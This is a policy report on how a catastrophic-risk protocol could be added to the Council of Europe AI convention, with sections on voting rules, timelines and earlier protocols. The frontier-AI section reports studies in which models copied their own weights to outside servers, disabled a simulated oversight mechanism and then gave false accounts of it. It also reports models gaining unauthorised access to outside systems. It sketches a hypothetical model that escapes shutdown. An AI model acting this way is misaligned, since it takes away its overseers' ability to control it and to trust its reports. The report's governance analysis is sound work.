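# A catastrophic-risk protocol to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

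## What is the Council of Europe's AI convention, and what would a catastrophic-risk protocol be?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (CETS No. 225, "the convention") is the first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024. States that join it commit to keeping the design, use and retirement of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its drafters worried mostly about discrimination, state repression and damage to democratic processes, but they wrote into the preamble that later instruments may supplement the treaty. A protocol on catastrophic risk, which does not currently exist, would be one such instrument. It would be a separate treaty, attached to the convention, with duties concerning the most capable AI systems and the worst harm they could do.

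### The organisation and the negotiations

The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. All 27 EU countries belong to it, but so do the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. It cannot pass laws that apply directly inside its member states. It works largely through treaties, which each state can choose whether to ratify. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. The EU can join some of these treaties in its own right, and Eunews reported that Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, signed the AI convention on the EU's behalf.

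By the Council of Europe's account, work on an AI treaty began in 2019, when an ad hoc committee (CAHAI) started to examine whether one was feasible. CAHAI finished in December 2021 with a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework, and a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 to negotiate the text. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* includes the CAI's terms of reference, under which it was to produce a binding instrument of general principles and could add further instruments, binding or not, on the use of AI "in specific sectors". The idea of supplementing the treaty with other instruments, as a protocol would, is therefore older than the treaty text. However, the most capable general-purpose models do not belong to a single sector such as health care or policing.

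The CAI met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024 and published three drafts. According to the Council of Europe's announcement of the treaty, the 46 member states and the EU negotiated it with 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. Only member states could vote in the committee. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

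The Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians, welcomed the finished draft on 16 April 2024 and proposed amendments. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, had the power to decide and adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. The convention opened for signature on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius.

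### What the treaty contains

The text that the Council of Europe (2024) published has 36 articles in eight chapters.

| Chapter | Articles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–3 | Purpose, definition of an AI system, scope |
| II. General obligations | 4–5 | Protection of human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law |
| III. Principles | 6–13 | Dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, safe innovation |
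| IV. Remedies | 14–15 | Documentation, complaints, procedural safeguards for people whom AI systems affect |
| V. Risks and adverse impacts | 16 | Risk assessment and mitigation, including testing and possible bans |
| VI. Implementation | 17–22 | Non-discrimination, public consultation, digital skills, existing rights |
| VII. Follow-up and co-operation | 23–26 | Conference of the Parties, reporting, exchange of information, national oversight |
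| VIII. Final clauses | 27–36 | Amendment, disputes, entry into force, accession, reservations, withdrawal |

The convention is less prescriptive than the table suggests. As a framework convention, it sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law and later instruments. Article 8 is typical. It requires each Party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks", but largely leaves that Party to decide what is adequate. Many articles oblige a state to "adopt or maintain" measures. In the explanatory report, a commentary by the drafters that is not an authoritative interpretation of the text, the Council of Europe (2024) explains that existing measures may be enough and that administrative measures will do.

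Article 16 is the closest the convention comes to a catastrophic-risk protocol. It requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must require testing before first use "where appropriate", and each state must assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. No article sets a capability level at which stricter duties begin, or specifies a test that a model must pass before its developer may continue. Article 3 also excludes national defence, much national-security activity and most research on unreleased systems from the convention's scope.

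As a framework convention, the treaty leaves room to add what is missing. In the preamble, the signatories recognise that it "may be supplemented by further instruments to address specific issues" in the lifecycle of AI systems. This allows further instruments but creates no duty to draft them, since a preamble isn't binding. Article 23 goes a little further by giving the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of those that have joined, the task of considering whether to supplement or amend the treaty.

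An additional protocol is a separate treaty that adds duties to an existing one and binds only the states that ratify it, while an amending protocol changes the text of the original. Most of what follows concerns additional protocols, because a state that disliked duties on catastrophic risk could stay in the convention and decline the protocol. That makes agreement easier to reach, but the state whose companies build the most dangerous systems might not join.

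### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, concentrates on the risks that arise at the frontier. It takes this focus from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The convention's drafters list the same declaration among the political texts that inspired their negotiations, so they knew of the concern when they finalized the convention.

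Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential institutions. An attacker could cause such harm deliberately, for example by using an AI model to help develop a biological weapon. Loss of control could cause it without malice. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They leave aside a slower, passive version, in which people lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions, without any system working against them.

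A hypothetical case shows what the definition covers. Suppose a company has trained a new model and has not released it, but its engineers use it to write software and run experiments, so it can execute code and access the company's computing cluster. The model copies its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to servers the company does not own and starts running there. Staff notice and shut down the original, but the copies keep running, and when a hosting firm closes one account, they move to machines elsewhere. Nobody knows how many copies there are. Each part of this case bears on some clause of the convention: the model is unreleased, the developer is private, and the servers may be in another country.

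Bengio and colleagues argue that such a scenario requires a model with both the capability and the propensity to undermine control, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

Opportunity is the easiest of these to find. Developers already use unreleased models for their own work, with broad permissions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assesses the dangers of its own systems, including unreleased ones, in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that, for the main kinds of misaligned behaviour it considers, catastrophic harm is more likely to come from use inside the company than from use by outside customers. (A misaligned model tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society.) A protocol that took effect only when a model went on sale would therefore miss internal use, which one leading developer considers the more likely source of such harm.

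The evidence on capability and propensity comes mostly from laboratories. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, when a model had the chance, it copied code, and weights that researchers had presented as its own, to new servers. Models in the same study, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. These experiments show that models can behave this way when researchers set up the situation, but they provide much less evidence of how often models would do so unprompted.

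Bengio and colleagues also reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks, and could not work alone for as long as a real escape would require. That part of their assessment is now out of date, because the replication results are for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both long superseded, and by their own figures the length of task that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

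Real incidents have also occurred, though on a far smaller scale than the hypothetical case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The models were attacking what they had been told were practice targets, which is very different from resisting shutdown. However, one of the incidents took place in January 2026 and was not discovered until August, and a duty to report incidents is of limited use if the developer does not know that one has occurred.

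Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time; others regard even human extinction as plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the dispute to differing expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. A more sceptical paper, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, but still recommends more research and continued monitoring of the abilities that would make loss of control possible.

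METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's case that its own models are safe enough. In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called their review relatively lightweight. They relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

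For a treaty, why the risk is low matters more than the finding that it is low. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the next generation of models can raise it, and the margin may already be thin. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. It again finds that the catastrophic risk from the July models is low, but METR adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

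### Where ratification stands

The convention is not yet in force, contrary to some web pages. Signing a treaty signals an intention to join it. A signatory becomes a Party, bound by the treaty's duties, when it formally consents, normally through ratification. Under Article 30, the convention enters into force only after five signatories have consented, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe.

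On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed 21 signatories (15 Council of Europe member states, five other states and the EU) and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May 2026, at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) gives the same number of signatures and names the EU as the first Party. The organisation's overview page lists no other Party.

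The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. It would then enter into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If four suitable signatories ratified in December 2026, that date would be 1 April 2027, more than seven years after CAHAI began its work.

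Until that day, the Conference of the Parties, the body that would consider supplements to the treaty, cannot meet. Governments that want rules for frontier AI also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting is riskier when an instrument takes years to negotiate and bring into force. But the convention already has a finished text, a clause that provides for additions, and signatures from several continents, and a new treaty would start with none of these.

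## How would a protocol be adopted, and what could it change?

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) has an article on amendments but none on protocols. The preamble and Article 23(2)(b) allow for supplements, but neither specifies who drafts a protocol, who votes on it or when it takes effect. The Council of Europe's explanatory report doesn't specify this either, and its list of tasks for the Conference of the Parties includes proposals for amendment but not supplementation.

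The Committee of Ministers' power to adopt a protocol comes from the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949). Under Article 15, the Committee considers what action would further the organisation's aim, "including the conclusion of conventions or agreements". A protocol counts as a treaty for this purpose, so the Committee could adopt one even if the AI convention didn't mention additions. The convention's preamble and Article 23 are useful mainly in argument, because a government that has signed the convention would struggle to say it didn't expect supplements.

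### The vote in the Committee of Ministers

Each of the 46 member states has one vote on the Committee of Ministers. Under Article 20(d) of the Statute, adopting a treaty requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all representatives entitled to sit on the Committee. A protocol would therefore need at least 24 votes in favour, and at least twice as many in favour as against. For example, it would pass with 24 votes for, 12 against and 10 abstentions. If all 46 states voted for or against, it would need 31 votes, so 16 states could block it.

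The same majority applies to opening a treaty for signature. The Committee adopted that rule in 1993 to reduce the number of decisions that required unanimity, according to the resolution reprinted in the Council of Europe Treaty Office's *Guide to procedures applicable to the daily management of acts* (2020). The Council of Europe's Statute lets the Committee require unanimity on a question of special importance, but only by a two-thirds vote, so a lone opponent could not use this provision to block a protocol.

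Non-member states have no vote in the Committee, even if they helped negotiate the convention, as the United States did. The EU has no vote either, although it is the only one to have ratified the convention.

### Four possible routes

Governments that wanted the Council of Europe to act on catastrophic risk could choose between four kinds of text.

| Route | Who can propose it | Who adopts it | Whom it binds | Can one state block it? |
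|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment under Article 28 | Any Party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties | The Committee of Ministers approves it, then every Party must accept it | All Parties | Yes: any Party, by not accepting |
| Amending protocol | Council of Europe committees, specialised ministers, the Parliamentary Assembly or the Committee of Ministers | The Committee of Ministers, by two-thirds | All Parties, normally once all have ratified | Normally yes: any Party, by not ratifying |
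| Additional protocol | Council of Europe committees, specialised ministers, the Parliamentary Assembly or the Committee of Ministers | The Committee of Ministers, by two-thirds | Only those that ratify | No |
| Recommendation | Council of Europe committees, the Parliamentary Assembly or the Committee of Ministers | The Committee of Ministers, by unanimity of the votes cast | Nobody | On paper yes: any member state, by voting against |

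Article 28, the convention's amendment procedure, is poorly suited to adding duties on frontier AI. An amendment takes effect on the thirtieth day after the last Party accepts it, so each new Party is another government that can delay it. The explanatory report (paragraph 149) describes the procedure as mainly for "relatively minor changes of a procedural and technical character" and suggests amending protocols for major ones. The Conference of the Parties, which does not exist yet, must also give an opinion on any amendment that a Party or the Committee of Ministers proposes.

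An amending protocol could make a major change, such as deleting the exclusion for research from Article 3, but it normally needs every Party's ratification. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office concedes that this can take a long time, but sees an advantage in having only one version of the treaty in force at any time. One exception is the protocol amending Convention 108, the organisation's data protection convention, which can take effect after five years among the states that have ratified it, provided that enough have done so. It isn't clear that drafters could do the same here. The Treaty Office also notes that a convention's own provisions govern its amendment, and Article 28 requires every Party to accept an amendment, so a Party that disliked the change would have grounds to object.

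A recommendation is quicker to produce than a protocol, and the Committee still uses them for AI. *Council of Europe places education at the heart of response* (Cuomo, 2026) describes one, adopted on 4 September 2026, to help people of all ages understand the technology. The Committee can ask governments what they have done about a recommendation but cannot require them to act on it. It also addresses recommendations to member states, so the United States, Canada and Japan are left out.

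The Statute requires more support for a recommendation than for a treaty, even though a recommendation is not binding. A recommendation needs unanimity among those who vote, although abstentions don't block it and practice may be looser than the rule. The difference makes more sense because, under a 1951 resolution also in the Council of Europe's guide, a treaty binds only the members that ratify it, so a government that loses the vote on a protocol can stay out of it.

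The additional protocol is therefore the only one of the four options that can create binding duties without giving any single state a veto, but its coverage would be uneven.

### What the model clauses would require

In 2017 the Committee of Ministers' deputies approved model final clauses for conventions and a separate set for additional protocols. These are the standard closing articles on signature, ratification and withdrawal. They are not compulsory, but the AI convention's drafters largely followed the set for conventions, so a protocol's drafters would probably start from the model clauses too.

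Under the model in the Council of Europe's guide, an additional protocol enters into force after five ratifications, including three by member states. Both numbers are in square brackets, which means drafters may change them. A state can ratify the protocol only if it has already consented to be bound by the convention or does so at the same time. If it later leaves the convention, it also leaves the protocol.

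Together these clauses mean that the protocol could not enter into force before the convention unless the protocol's drafters lowered the threshold. The convention has the same threshold, and everyone who ratifies the protocol must have ratified the convention, so by the time five qualifying signatories had ratified the protocol, the convention would have its five too. If all five ratified both texts on the same day, the two treaties would enter into force together.

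The model for additional protocols has no article on reservations, the statements by which a state excludes or changes certain duties when it joins a treaty. The convention itself allows only one reservation, for federal states. If a protocol had no rule on reservations, Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and change treaties, would probably apply. It permits reservations unless they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A government could then ratify a catastrophic-risk protocol, exclude internal use of AI models and argue that the rest of the protocol still served its purpose. A clause ruling out reservations would prevent that dispute.

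### Could a protocol go further than the convention?

Article 1 ties the convention's aim to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters did not intend to regulate AI technologies "as such", and the treaty's object and purpose stay within the organisation's mandate. A protocol that obliged developers to stop training a model at a certain capability level would come close to regulating the technology as such, and an opponent could argue that it was no longer a supplement to a human-rights treaty.

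The Vienna Convention offers that opponent little help. It uses a treaty's object and purpose as a limit on specific acts. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending. Article 41 allows some of a treaty's parties to modify it among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit this, the other parties keep their rights and obligations, and the change does not depart from a provision essential to the treaty's purpose as a whole. These rules guard against weakening a treaty. They do not prevent some of its parties from promising one another more. (The Vienna Convention covers treaties between states, but lawyers generally treat its main rules as custom that applies to the EU as well.)

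The AI convention supports the same conclusion. Article 22 preserves each Party's freedom to grant "a wider measure of protection", and the Council of Europe's commentary on that article mentions future binding international instruments as well as domestic law. Article 27(1) lets Parties keep applying agreements on the same subject if these are consistent with the convention's object and purpose, but it is less relevant here because the drafters had earlier agreements in mind.

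An additional protocol could also widen the convention's scope for the states that accept it. Article 3(3) says that "this Convention" does not apply to most research on systems not yet available for use, but it does not forbid states to accept duties on such research in another treaty. If Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were all Parties to the convention, and only Norway and the United Kingdom ratified a protocol covering unreleased models, those two would owe each other the new duties. They could not demand them of Switzerland, whose rights and duties under the convention would stay the same.

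The protocol would need its own article on scope that expressly overrides Article 3(3) between its parties. If it simply adopted the convention's scope by cross-reference, it would also adopt the exclusions, and a duty to test unreleased models might then apply to almost none of them.

An additional protocol could not impose duties on Parties to the Convention that did not join it, or change Article 23 for them. If the protocol's parties wanted a body with stronger powers than the Conference, they would therefore probably have to create and fund one themselves. The protocol also could not cover national defence, which Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute excludes from the organisation's scope. Even recommending a change to that article requires a unanimous vote.

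Calling the text an "additional protocol" would not avoid these limits. According to the Council of Europe's guide, a protocol's name does not determine its nature, and the clauses for amending protocols should apply to any protocol meant to change the convention's articles and become part of them. The guide also advises against mixing amendments and new provisions in one protocol, because amendments normally need ratification by every party and additions do not. Advocates of a catastrophic-risk protocol would be better off not amending the convention's text.

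The objection about the organisation's mandate is therefore mainly political. The Statute's aim extends to common action in scientific and legal matters as well as human rights, and the governments that would judge whether catastrophic risk falls within the mandate would also vote on the protocol. If they thought the protocol strayed too far from the convention, they could adopt a free-standing treaty by the same majority. That treaty would lack the link to the convention's definitions and institutions, but states could join it without first accepting the AI convention.

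### Who would draft it

A steering committee, a group of ministers or the Parliamentary Assembly can suggest a treaty, but the Committee of Ministers must add the work to the organisation's programme. Experts then write the text and its explanatory report. The obvious body to draft this protocol is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which took over in 2026 from the committee that negotiated the convention. The Committee of Ministers could also create a separate drafting committee under Article 17 of the Statute.

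The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), taken from document CM(2025)131, sets out CDNET's mandate from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2027. Until the Conference of the Parties exists, CDNET acts as custodian of the convention and promotes signatures and ratifications. It may also propose "standard-setting activities", and once a year it advises the Committee of Ministers on future priorities, including possible new activities. These powers allow it to suggest a protocol but not to start negotiating one.

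The current list of tasks includes no protocol and nothing on frontier AI or loss of control. The closest item is a general instruction to represent the Council of Europe in outside initiatives, including the G7's reporting framework for developers of advanced AI. Seven of the list's 11 deliverables concern HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's non-binding method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The others include a mapping study of trends in the use of AI, due by 30 June 2027, and a report on the organisation's "strategic vision" for emerging technologies, due by the end of 2027.

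CDNET's first plenary, in April 2026, kept to this programme. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), dated 8 June, records work on the HUDERIA tools and a decision to set up a working group for the mapping study. Members had not yet settled whether the committee would deal only with AI. Subjects of particular interest in their discussion of the mapping study and the vision report included quantum technologies, neurotechnology, online hate speech, AI companions and "robotics and autonomous tools". The draft records no discussion of loss of control, though the subject of autonomous tools might lead to one. The Council of Europe's official notice, *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026), also mentions the convention's progress and the HUDERIA work.

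At the second plenary, on 21–23 October 2026, CDNET adopted two HUDERIA components, according to the Council of Europe. One covers involving stakeholders and the other roles and responsibilities in AI projects. Both were due by the end of the year, so the committee is on schedule.

The mapping study is probably the best opportunity for anyone who wants a protocol. It has to come before the vision report, and a risk the study omits will be harder to add to the strategy. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* page lists the third plenary for 6–8 April 2027, less than three months before the study is due.

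CDNET would have limits as a drafting body. Its members represent governments and work on digital governance and law, so they would need outside help to write a capability threshold or a test for an AI model. The EU and observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan attend without a vote. Even small matters can stall. When Türkiye objected in April to one organisation's application for observer status, members could not agree on whether to refer the dispute to a higher body and put off the decision until June. The dispute involved a special rule on observers, so it is weak evidence of how a treaty negotiation would go.

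### A calendar

If the fifth qualifying ratification of the convention came on 15 January 2027, the three-month waiting period would end on 15 April, and the convention would enter into force on the first day of the following month, 1 May. The Conference of the Parties would have until 1 May 2028 to adopt its rules of procedure. It must adopt them by consensus, so a single Party could delay them by maintaining an objection.

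Most of the work on a protocol could be done before either date. The table follows the sequence in the Council of Europe's guide and adds the Conference's separate role under Article 23.

| Step | Who acts | Must the convention be in force first? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | CDNET, specialised ministers, the Parliamentary Assembly or the Committee of Ministers | No |
| Discussion of supplements under Article 23 | Conference of the Parties | Yes |
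| Mandate to draft | Committee of Ministers | No |
| Draft text and explanatory report | CDNET or another expert committee | No |
| Legal approval of the draft | The Council of Europe's legal advice directorate | No |
| Opinion on the draft | Parliamentary Assembly | No |
| Adoption and opening for signature | Committee of Ministers | No |
| Signature | Signatories and Parties to the convention | No |
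| Ratification | Each signatory, if it has ratified the convention or does so at the same time | No |
| Entry into force | Follows automatically from the required ratifications | In effect yes, under the model clauses |

Drafting would take most of the time. The convention was adopted about 25 months after the drafting committee first met, and it opened for signature less than four months later. If CDNET received a mandate to draft a protocol in its next term and began in January 2028, then at the same pace the protocol would be adopted in about February 2030 and open for signature around June. Even if five qualifying signatories ratified it that day, it could not take effect before autumn 2030. A short protocol might go faster, and the Committee of Ministers could save some months by changing CDNET's mandate during 2027. But a dispute over how to define a dangerous model could easily use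 up the time saved.

National ratification is harder to predict. Under the 1951 resolution, each member state undertakes to put a new treaty before its competent authorities within a year, or eighteen months in exceptional circumstances. The resolution sets no deadline for their decision, and no member state had ratified the AI convention by late October 2026.

There are still reasons to wait for the Conference to meet before drafting a protocol. The Council of Europe's explanatory report presents the Conference as a way to give all Parties an equal part in decisions, and non-European Parties would have a say there that they lack in the Committee of Ministers. A protocol drafted earlier could look like a European text that others are allowed to sign. Some governments might also delay ratifying the convention until they saw the protocol.

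But waiting would make the protocol depend on four more ratifications, which governments have no deadline to complete. The Committee of Ministers could avoid much of the problem by inviting the convention's non-European signatories into the drafting from the start, as it did for the convention. Those states could then help shape the text before deciding whether to join, though they would still have no vote on its adoption.

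## What happened when other Council of Europe treaties gained protocols?

Council of Europe protocols have usually taken years to get enough ratifications to enter into force. Three of the organisation's treaties offer the best comparisons for an AI protocol. The Oviedo Convention on biomedicine gained a protocol banning human cloning, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime gained protocols on racist content and electronic evidence, and Convention 108 on data protection has an amending protocol that has been pending since 2018. Most of the biomedicine and cybercrime figures below come from the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) and its *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

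| Treaty | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed | In force | Years from opening | Ratifications and accessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention | 4 April 1997 | 5, including 4 member states | 1 December 1999 | 2.7 | 31 (November 2025) |
| Protocol on human cloning | 12 January 1998 | 5, including 4 member states | 1 March 2001 | 3.1 | 24 (November 2025) |
| Budapest Convention | 23 November 2001 | 5, including 3 member states | 1 July 2004 | 2.6 | 84 (October 2026) |
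| Protocol on racist and xenophobic content | 28 January 2003 | 5 | 1 March 2006 | 3.1 | 38 (June 2026) |
| Protocol on electronic evidence | 12 May 2022 | 5 | Not by June 2026 | More than 4 | 4 (June 2026) |
| Convention 108 | 28 January 1981 | 5 member states | 1 October 1985 | 4.7 | 55 (2025) |
| Protocol amending Convention 108 | 10 October 2018 | All Parties, or 38 after five years | Not by November 2026 | More than 8 | 34 (November 2026) |

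All three parent treaties needed only five ratifications to take effect, as the AI convention does. None of the four protocols in the table took effect faster than its parent.

### The ban on human cloning

The Oviedo Convention covers medical matters such as consent, genetic testing and research on patients. Its cloning protocol is the closest precedent for banning a technology through a human-rights treaty.

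In February 1997, researchers in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. The convention opened for signature that April without an article on cloning, because governments had settled its text the year before. In the preamble to the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), the signatories express concern about research on cloning mammals by embryo splitting, which divides an early embryo into identical twins, and by nuclear transfer, the method used to create Dolly, which moves a cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed.

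The Parliamentary Assembly had called for a ban on human cloning in 1986, before Dolly was born, as it recalled in its opinion on the draft protocol, *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997). It gave that opinion in September 1997, and the protocol opened for signature in Paris the following January, less than 11 months after Dolly was announced. The AI convention took about 29 months from the drafting committee's first meeting to the opening for signature, but the cloning protocol was far easier to write. It has eight articles, five of them final clauses, and its core is a single sentence prohibiting any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another.

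The signatories based the ban on human dignity. In a passage of the preamble reprinted by Global Health Rights, a health law database, they condemn the "instrumentalisation of human beings" through the deliberate creation of genetically identical people. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the protocol adds that cloning threatens human identity because it would allow a third party to determine someone's genetic make-up in advance. In *Looking for a Meaning of Dignity in the Bioethics Convention*, Cutas (2005) asks whether the concept of dignity in the two treaties is coherent. The concept's vagueness may have helped governments agree that cloning offended human dignity, since they didn't have to settle what dignity is.

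The dignity argument also didn't depend on how likely harm was. A government could think it wrong to clone a person even if the child would be healthy. Few governments think training a powerful AI model is wrong in itself. The case for restricting such a model rests on what it might do, so a catastrophic-risk protocol would need evidence and thresholds that the cloning ban didn't need.

Even the one-sentence ban on human cloning was open to dispute. When the Netherlands signed in May 1998, it declared that it understood "human being" to mean only someone who has been born. Under that interpretation, cloning an embryo for research would be lawful as long as nobody intended a birth. A protocol that depended on whether a model was "capable" of escaping human control would give governments much more to interpret.

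The protocol opened for signature nearly two years before its parent treaty took effect. No state had ratified the convention at that point, and Slovakia became the first to do so three days later. Slovakia, Slovenia and Greece ratified the protocol before the end of 1998, so it had three of the five ratifications it needed when the convention entered into force. This is a direct precedent for drafting, signing and even ratifying an AI protocol before the Conference of the Parties exists.

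Nineteen countries signed the protocol on the first day, but Britain, where Dolly was born, did not. Laurance explained in *The Independent* in January 1998 that Britain had not yet signed the parent convention, which had opened during a general election campaign, and that the new government was still consulting on it. By November 2025 Britain had still signed neither the convention nor the protocol.

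Germany, Belgium and Poland abstained when the Committee of Ministers voted to adopt the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine and Explanatory Report*. Their abstentions did not prevent adoption, but none of the three has ratified the convention or its cloning protocol, though Poland later signed both. France and Italy signed the cloning protocol on the day it opened for signature and have never ratified it. Outside Europe, the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia could have signed but did not.

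These absences did less damage than the list suggests. Britain and Germany ban reproductive cloning in their own law, and scientists have not confirmed the birth of a cloned human anywhere. The protocol's contribution is hard to judge, since few laboratories or companies had much to gain from cloning a person. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, compete for an enormous market, and a country that stayed out of an AI protocol could hope to attract some of their business.

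### The cybercrime protocols

The Budapest Convention requires its Parties to criminalise offences such as hacking and computer fraud, and to help one another investigate them. Its drafters also considered making it an offence to spread racist propaganda through computer systems. Many delegations supported the idea, but others, including the United States, objected on free speech grounds. The drafters therefore left racist content to a protocol, which opened for signature 14 months after the convention.

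The split allowed the United States to ratify the convention in 2006 without accepting duties that its constitution would not permit. It has never signed the racism protocol, and neither have Japan and the United Kingdom, which have also joined the convention. According to the Council of Europe, the convention had 82 Parties on 2 June 2026 and the racism protocol had 38. Only five of the protocol's Parties (Benin, Morocco, Paraguay, Rwanda and Senegal) are not members of the Council of Europe.

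The absence of the United States would weaken an AI protocol more than it weakened the racism protocol. A state that has ratified the racism protocol can still prosecute people who spread racist material from its own territory, whatever American law allows, but a party to an AI protocol could do much less about a model that escaped from an American developer's computers.

By contrast, the electronic evidence protocol has wide support but very few ratifications. It provides for direct co-operation with service providers in other countries to obtain subscriber information, faster help in emergencies and joint investigation teams, according to the Council of Europe's *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* shows that the United States signed on the opening day.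 By June 2026 another 47 states had signed without ratifying. Only Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica, 5% of the parent treaty's members, had ratified it.

National legislation probably explains much of the delay. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that between 30 and 40 countries have been reforming their laws in line with the protocol. At the end of 2025, 52 states had signed it but only two had ratified it. So the protocol seems to have influenced lawmakers well before it could bind any state. An AI protocol might do the same if it gave them a usable model for incident reporting or pre-release testing. But many countries would need new legislation to impose those duties, so many signatures on the first day would be a poor guide to when the protocol would take effect.

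The Convention on Cybercrime has spread much further than either of its protocols. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa could sign from the start because they helped to negotiate it. Other non-member countries need an invitation. Seychelles received one in June 2025, valid for five years, along with observer status in the committee that oversees the convention. The Council of Europe's *Seychelles invited to accede to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) credits the invitation partly to the organisation's training and support projects. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* lists Seychelles as acceding in September 2026 and Kazakhstan in October, bringing the total to 84. All 14 states that the Council of Europe lists as having acceded between December 2023 and May 2026 are outside Europe.

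A government that joins the Cybercrime Convention can ask other Parties for help with its own investigations, and the help becomes more useful as more countries join. When Kazakhstan acceded, for example, it named an authority for extradition, another for legal assistance and a contact point that other countries' police can reach at any hour. The Oviedo Convention offers much less practical benefit, because a state that bans cloning at home gains little from another state's ban. That difference may help explain why the Cybercrime Convention has 84 Parties and the Oviedo Convention has 31, although it may also matter that nearly every government wants help with cybercrime.

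A catastrophic-risk protocol that only imposed restrictions would resemble the cloning ban. If it also gave its Parties early warning of incidents, access to test results or help in tracing a model that had copied itself abroad, its benefits would be closer to those that attract governments to the Budapest Convention. These benefits would depend on states with frontier developers taking part, because those states would have most of the information to share. Marc Rotenberg, who took part in drafting the AI convention, thinks the United States played a significant role in persuading observer states to join the Budapest Convention and expected it to do the same for the AI convention.

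### The data protection amendment

Convention 108 dates from 1981 and sets rules for handling personal data. By 2025, 46 member states and nine non-member states had ratified it. The Council of Europe has supplemented it with an additional protocol and tried to rewrite it with an amending protocol, so the two methods can be compared on the same treaty.

The additional protocol, on supervisory authorities and transfers of data abroad, opened for signature on 8 November 2001. It entered into force 2.6 years later, on 1 July 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*. The amending protocol opened for signature in October 2018 and still had not entered into force eight years later.

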